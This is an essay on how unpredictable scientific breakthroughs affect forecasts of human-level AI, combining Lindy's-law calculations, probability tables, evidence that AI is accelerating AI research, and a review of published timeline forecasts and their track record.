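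The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought it obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone in 1957 who had known exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further, according to noah's notes' *The Unknowable Future*. He says no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when the outcome depends on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. He separates prediction, which follows from what we know now, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. His example of a prophet is Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already found the most important fundamental laws. Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

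### Content and rate

Popper's argument shows that nobody can fully describe a discovery before making it, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often discoveries come. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

Progress in AI has been regular enough for estimates of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, though nobody in 2019 could have listed the ideas responsible. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly what the existing trend on Epoch AI's index predicted, although outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had built the model. Deutsch could answer that extending a trend explains nothing, and that the trend may change as soon as somebody discovers something important. He would be right about that risk,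 but a forecast can be useful even if it might turn out to be wrong.

But a steady total is little help in predicting any one discovery. Suppose discoveries arrive at random and independently. If forecasters expect 100 of them in a decade, the actual number will typically differ by about 10, or 10%. If they expect one, it will typically differ by about one, or 100%. Hundreds of small improvements can therefore add up to a smooth curve even though the date of a single indispensable idea is almost entirely uncertain.

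Deutsch's stricter view is that there is no probability at all, so it doesn't favour early or late dates. Someone who holds it can't call human-level AI by 2032 either extremely unlikely or a serious possibility.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the Wrights

People who expect surprises often tell two stories. In the first, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power, and within a day Leo Szilard had worked out how to produce it. In the second, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

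Both stories are roughly true but incomplete. Rutherford spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and The Times reported the next day that he had said anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was talking about bombarding atoms with accelerated particles, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy. Szilard later recalled that the report annoyed him and that he thought of a chain reaction while crossing a London street. The reaction would sustain itself if each neutron that split an atom released two more.

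In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, but he didn't know of any element that could sustain one. He applied for a patent in 1934, spent years looking at the wrong elements and had almost given up by the end of 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits. The first reactor ran in December 1942. The wait was about a day for the idea, five years for the discovery that uranium splits and nine years for a working reactor.

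Szilard's case also slightly weakens Popper's second step. For five years he could say what the missing discovery would have to do but could not make it. AI researchers who ask for a system that learns continually without forgetting are in a similar position.

The source for the Wright story is a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, seven years after the event. The number of years he predicted is uncertain. In a later court case he remembered predicting that people would not fly in the brothers' lifetime, and a biography that Orville authorised gives the figure as a thousand years. The brothers had just come home from a disappointing season of gliding when Wilbur made the prediction. That autumn they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were unreliable. This ordinary testing ended Wilbur's pessimism within a few months.

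These stories show that a leading expert can be confident, well placed and badly wrong about a date. They can't show how often this happens, because people remember them for the surprise. It is just as easy to find experts who expected breakthroughs too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A correct date can mislead too. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells had a scientist unlock atomic energy in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea, but that match doesn't show that novelists can predict when discoveries will happen.

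### The age of a paradigm

In May 2026, Scott Alexander tried to estimate a probability from almost no information. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who say that language models can never become human-level AI, that a new paradigm is necessary, and that the danger is therefore remote. He accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes that the third follows from them.

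He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which things that have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. If a paradigm has lasted T years, then

chance of a successor within t years = t / (T + t)

We are probably looking at the paradigm at no special point in its life, so there is a 25% chance that it is in its last quarter. In that case, the nine years since the transformer are at least three quarters of its life, and it has at most three years left. Similarly, there is a 50% chance that it is past its midpoint and has at most nine years left. Many people who expect language models to be enough think human-level AI will come in about three years, so a 25% chance of a new paradigm in that time makes the need for one little comfort.

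The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander calculates the result for the transformer and for deep learning, and the formula also applies to the other landmarks on his list.

| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
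| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The rows describe different events. The first is about the next idea as big as reasoning models, which will probably come soon but is less likely to be enough to close the gap. The last is about something that would replace layered neural networks altogether. Anyone who uses the formula must first decide how big the missing idea is, and the five-year chance ranges from 8% to 71% depending on that decision.

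A successor to the transformer might also fall short of human-level AI. If the next paradigm had an even chance of supplying whatever is missing, the 25% would fall to about 12%, plus a little in case two new paradigms arrive within the three years.

The assumption that we are looking at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask what will replace a method once they notice its limits, which would make a successor more likely than the formula suggests. But Alexander argues that the big laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. He thinks they would turn to proposals they already have only when progress stopped, and that the search would take a few months. If so, the timing depends mostly on when language models stop improving, and little on their age. That conclusion fits his final advice to extrapolate from current progress better than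 it fits his calculation.

Alexander answers the objection that the easy ideas are gone by arguing that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait for the next breakthrough. His list seems to support him, since the gaps between its last five landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. But people writing about the recent past include advances that later historians might drop, and the list's 2024 entry may be one of them.

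The calculation works well as a reply to people who think a new paradigm must be decades away, since nine years without a successor is no reason to expect fifty more. But it is a weak forecast because it ignores nearly everything we know about AI.

### When several ideas are missing

Alexander's calculation is about one new paradigm. If human-level AI needs several separate discoveries, the chance of an early date falls quickly as the number needed rises. Suppose discoveries of the necessary size arrive at random, once every nine years on average, and each fills one gap. The expected number in five years is 5/9, or 0.56, so the chance of none is e^(−0.56), or 57%, and the chance of at least one is 43%. The chance of at least two is 11%, and of at least three is 2%.

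| Discoveries needed | All within 5 years, one after another | All within 5 years, separate teams at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 11% | 18% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

The last column assumes that separate teams work on the problems in parallel from the start, each with its own 43% chance of success within five years. For three problems, the chance that all succeed is 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43, or 8%. This is four times the chance when the discoveries come one after another, but it assumes about three times as much effective research. If the same people divided their time among three problems, each discovery might come only once in 27 years, and the chance of getting all three within five years would be about 0.5%.

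Parallel work also requires problems that don't depend on each other's solutions. Nobody could design a uranium reactor before Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. Similarly, if a system can't form new concepts until it can retain what it learns, the team working on concept formation has to wait for the team working on retention.

Several other assumptions matter as much. The nine-year figure comes from the age of the transformer, not from an average of past breakthroughs. The discoveries may not be independent, because one could make the next much easier or close two gaps at once. Some may already be in published papers, unnoticed. The calculation also leaves out any time needed to develop and scale the ideas once they are found. And it assumes that only a discovery can close each gap, although steady improvement has closed several supposed gaps in language models.

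The forecast depends more on the number of missing ideas than on almost anything else. Two people can agree on how unpredictable discoveries are, but if one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks three are, their estimates of the chance that AI reaches human level in the next five years can differ by a factor of twenty.

### Faster research

Both calculations use the past to predict how fast ideas will come. In 2026 there was good evidence that AI had begun to change that pace. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, looking at unpublished data on models, computation and staff, and interviewing about 15 people. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

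The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models' scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting researchers rather than doing research alone.

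The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes other laboratories' models. Infobae reported that the earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk handing other companies a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

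Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Capability depends on algorithms and on training computation. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery goes up only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher, partly because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster.

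In informal polls, staff at Anthropic gave a similar figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those answers very weak evidence. On Cotra's assumptions, even a tenfold gain in labour makes better algorithms arrive only about three times as fast, so a productivity gain of this size would not speed up algorithmic progress by the same factor.

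If the big missing ideas also came twice as fast, the next five years would equal ten at the old rate. The chance of getting one necessary discovery would rise from 43% to 67%, and the chance of getting three from 2% to 10%. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as a factor of 1.3 or as high as a factor of 3, which would put the chance of three discoveries between 4% and 23%.

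But most improvement on well-specified tasks comes from refining known methods, and that refinement may speed up without new paradigms arriving any sooner. The best direct evidence on this is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing text to train a language model on. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't count. Each run had 40 hours on one chip.

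The main measure is how much computing time a model saves. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less computation, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. The quality of the final results, however, kept doubling about every 15 months without accelerating.

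Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI systems' official entries by originality. Many combined or adapted published methods, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. None of the roughly 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs contained one either. The experts also invented nothing. Of their entries, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one. People seldom come up with an idea like the transformer in 40 hours of computing time. The study therefore leaves open whether AI can produce such an idea, and shows only that it can do very well on these tasks without one.

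TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the two models they tried lost roughly half their efficiency. Early work on a new paradigm has no scoring method at all, and Byrnes and others expect it to look worse than existing systems for years.

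AI could still indirectly speed up the discovery of a new paradigm. If agents take over routine engineering, people have more time for odd ideas and can test them with less work. But the companies may also use the saved time to improve language models, which makes money sooner.

It is unclear whether research will keep getting faster. The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement calls acceleration self-sustaining if better algorithms make algorithms improve faster while outside inputs such as hardware stay fixed. Estimates from past data suggest that acceleration was not self-sustaining without some extra feedback, such as AI doing research. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the paper's model and found that acceleration in a fully automated laboratory would be self-sustaining over most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be self-sustaining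 only in the upper half of the range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, so a fully automated laboratory is still hypothetical.

METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Specialists had not foreseen the speed-up in research. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

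### Wider in both directions

The rate of discovery is therefore uncertain as well as the date of each one. The earlier table took an average of one discovery every nine years as known. Suppose instead that all anyone knows is that the present paradigm has lasted nine years, as in Alexander's calculation. The chance of n discoveries within t years then becomes

(t / (9 + t))ⁿ

An early first discovery would be a sign that the rate is high, which makes an early second one likelier too.

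| Discoveries needed | Within 5 years, rate known | Within 5 years, rate unknown | Still waiting after 50 years, rate known | Still waiting after 50 years, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 36% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 3% | 28% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 39% |

If three discoveries are needed, not knowing the rate more than doubles the chance of success within five years, but it also raises the chance of waiting more than fifty years, from 9% to 39%. The median wait rises from 24 years to 35. If only one discovery is needed, the median wait rises from six years to nine, and the chance of an early success falls slightly.

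Because discoveries are so unpredictable, someone who was sure that human-level AI was thirty years away should take the near future more seriously, and someone who was sure it was three years away but thinks it requires a new idea should give more weight to a long delay. Moving the whole forecast nearer requires other evidence, such as METR's finding that research has sped up, or a good reason to think that few ideas are missing.

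## What do published forecasts say, and how do they allow for breakthroughs?

Forecasts published in 2026 for roughly human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050. The earliest comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

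Larger panels expect AGI to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, gave 2047. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast and collects several other people's.

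| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | – |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | – |
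| Toby Ord | early 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away |
| Superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2047, if this century | – |
| AI experts | spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if this century | middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 25% by the early 2030s |

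Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, fell from about 50 years to about 5. Ord notes that the site's combined forecast still covers a very wide range of dates.

### Different dates for different events

To meet the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI by this definition, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one. AI could therefore take over AI research in 2027 and still not meet the panel's definition for years.

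The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

The experts were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen after AGI arrives. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics found that an earlier report from the panel had mishandled a similarly worded question, and the institute corrected it.

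The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the event is nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust any single date from such a survey.

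Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement between these forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of the panel's standard for AGI, apart from the limit on cost. The AI Futures Project gives such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Some of the conflict comes from timing, because the panel answered about six months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project was also more cautious then. In August, a reader commented on its blog that Kokotajlo had just lowered his estimate of the chance of such a system by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%.

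### Where breakthroughs enter the methods

Several of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts simply extend a trend. One tracks research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, and predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Another uses employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third extends the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027.

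None of these methods has a separate term for breakthroughs. The data already include the effects of earlier ones, such as reasoning models, which helped make the recent trend steep. Extending that trend assumes that new ideas will keep coming fast enough to sustain it. It also leaves out any missing ability that the chosen measure doesn't cover. For example, if original research requires forming new concepts, AI could reach the target for choosing experiments and still fail to replace researchers.

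An even simpler method extrapolates revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year and that their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion in roughly six years, at the end of 2031 (4.1⁶ is about 4,750). The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but points out that revenue trends often change and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI. A breakthrough could affect this forecast only by changing how much customers spend.

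The project's full model makes more of its assumptions explicit. It simulates many possible futures, and one of its main parameters is the effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) that AI needs to automate programming completely. The model originally set this requirement using METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. If AI needs a new idea, the true requirement might be enormous, or it might be that no amount of computation is enough.

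Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the factor, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. Suppose AI doubles programmers' speed and the remainder doubles every six months. Reaching an uplift of 33 would then take two and a half years, because the remainder has to double five times, from 1 to 32. This measure is closer to the goal, but the method still assumes that today's kind of improvement leads all the way there.

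In November the group reran the model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure follows from METR's estimates if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

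This result deserves less trust than the simple trends. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The result uses only the simulations that match the speed-up, so it relies on the model's most unusual futures just after the model had failed badly. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

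Another method is to use the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, then predict that AGI will arrive when developers have that much. This assumes that someone will have found a suitable algorithm by then, so the forecast includes the breakthrough without separately estimating when it will happen.

Members of an expert panel each allow for breakthroughs by intuition, and the published median doesn't show how. The panel's shorter-range answers suggest its members expect progress to slow. They were told that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so each would have to take at least two and a half years. The experts may expect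 current methods to run into problems, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

### Combining two scenarios

A forecaster can make the role of a breakthrough explicit by writing two forecasts and giving each a weight. Suppose that if current methods are enough, the chance of human-level AI within t years is

A(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/3)

so the median wait is three years. In the other scenario, AI needs a new idea. The wait for the idea follows Scott Alexander's formula for a nine-year-old paradigm, and turning it into a finished system takes three more years. For any t above 3, the chance is then

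B(t) = (t − 3) / (t + 6)

If w is the probability that current methods are enough, the combined forecast is

P(t) = w × A(t) + (1 − w) × B(t)

| Chance that current methods are enough | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 69% | 90% | 3 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 30% | 58% | 81% | 4 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 19% | 43% | 67% | 6 years | 39 years |
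| 20% | 7% | 28% | 53% | 9 years | 66 years |
| 0% | 0% | 18% | 44% | 12 years | 84 years |

Doubt about current methods delays a forecast's later dates much more than its median. When w falls from 100% to 50%, the median wait doubles, but the wait for a 90% chance almost quadruples.

Good news about current methods, by contrast, shortens the near end of a forecast more than the far end. If their median wait falls from three years to one and a half while w stays at 50%, the combined median falls from six years to about 4.4, but the wait for a 90% chance remains 39 years. METR's finding should therefore shorten the near end, but it should shorten the far end only if it also makes a new idea likely to come sooner or less likely to be necessary.

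The weights should change as time passes. If w starts at 50% and ten years go by without human-level AI, the probability that it needs a new idea rises to 85%. Someone who still expected it within three years then would not have taken those ten years into account.

### Are current methods enough?

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

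This result counts the people who have doubts without measuring how strong the doubts are, so it doesn't supply a value for w, though it is often used as evidence against short timelines. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months when the survey came out, so one respondent might have counted them as a new approach and another as a current one. In the example above, even someone who gave current methods only a 20% chance would put the probability of human-level AI within five years at 28%.

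Some sceptics go much further and put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. In autumn 2025 they argued that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can score, language models mostly memorise, larger models were bringing smaller gains, and AI had done little for the economy. They expected agents to improve slowly because there is no internet-sized dataset of people using computers to train them on. They concluded that AGI would need a new paradigm, and that going from an idea to a working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years.

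Events have since contradicted much of this. In 2026 agents learned to finish some software tasks that take people a week, Astra worked out unfamiliar games, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. The sceptics' definition of AGI has held up better, because it requires a system to be as reliable as people and to learn as efficiently. Current systems still make too many mistakes in office work, and their weights don't change as they gain experience.

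Even if the sceptics are right about the missing abilities, 0.1% is far too low. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI needs a new paradigm and 99% sure that a new paradigm would take too long. If current methods are enough, they give them a 10% chance of getting there in time. Their overall probability is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.5%, which is 15 times the sceptics' limit. To get below 0.1%, they would need to be nearly certain about every one of these judgments. Language models also went from an obscure idea in 2018 to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in seven years. That progress makes near-certainty about the next seven years hard to defend, although a sceptic can fairly reply that the result still wasn't AGI.

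### How earlier forecasts did

Most forecasts made between 2022 and 2025 underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, AI researchers thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python programs until about 2027. At the end of 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

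One-year forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, mostly recruited online by a newsletter about AI.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
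| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in the year, more than the two- to threefold growth many people assumed.

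Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, which may have skewed the survey toward fast predictions. Even so, those with longer timelines did slightly better on the 2025 questions, though the difference was too small to mean much. Predicting next year's benchmarks correctly seems to be little guide to who is right about AGI, since two people can expect the same scores and disagree about whether those scores lead to human-level ability.

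The errors were larger over a longer period. Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had been slowest to expect progress. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

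Progress was also slower at first than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, later revised to about 75%. By November, the group believed AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

Their forecasts have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022, although he didn't always forecast the same event. At the end of 2025, the group's model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030. The AI Futures Project's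 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising forecasts in light of evidence is reasonable, but such large changes suggest that each forecast should have been less confident.

New ideas caused some of the forecasting errors. Anyone forecasting in 2022 would have had to anticipate reasoning models, which didn't yet exist. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, which suggested to them that developers still had better techniques to find.

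But reasoning models were public by 2025, and forecasters mostly misjudged how fast the field would move with them. Todd says he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last and often guessed halfway between the old and new rates. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. From about a week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to two weeks in spring 2027.

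Todd's mistake about mathematics was partly of a different kind. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He underestimated how far an existing ability would extend, and the progress that showed this didn't require a new paradigm.

This record is a reason to move slow forecasts earlier, but most of the questions concerned tasks that a computer can score, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts of broad economic effects were less clearly wrong. Todd and most others expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and that is what happened. Some famous predictions also set dates that were far too early, such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years.

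### Planning with a wide forecast

Ord thinks people should stop arguing about whether AI timelines are short or long and plan for a broad range. He argues that because well-informed experts disagree, it is unreasonable to be confident that one's own side is right. Many of these experts also give wide forecasts. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. Summarizing this forecast by its median, as "four years", would mislead almost everyone who heard it.

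Officials could easily misuse such a forecast by planning only for the most convenient date, or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them.

He also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may neglect slower projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. When he wrote, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that took five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its expected value. Plans for later dates also have to allow for change, since by 2035 there may be different leading companies, governments and methods of building AI.

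How much this advice favours slow projects depends on the probabilities. Suppose one project delivers 10 units of benefit almost immediately and another delivers 30 in five years, but only if transformative AI hasn't arrived first. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the slow project has an expected benefit of 24 units, so it is the better choice. If the chance is 80%, its expected benefit falls to 6 units and the fast project is better. The two are equal when the chance is two in three.

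The AI Futures Project's November forecast would put many people past that point. The project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds the project's dates a little too confident and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He says a good plan needs no more time than that and has a fallback in case AI takes longer.

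Ord's argument from disagreement also has a weakness, because experts may disagree less than their dates suggest if they forecast different events or answered before important evidence came out. Combining an August forecast with a November one, or a date for automated research with a date for automating every office job, widens the range without telling a planner anything about the future. A planner has to choose the event that matters for the decision before asking how uncertain its date is. Someone deciding how to supervise automated research needs to be ready years before someone deciding how to retrain accountants.
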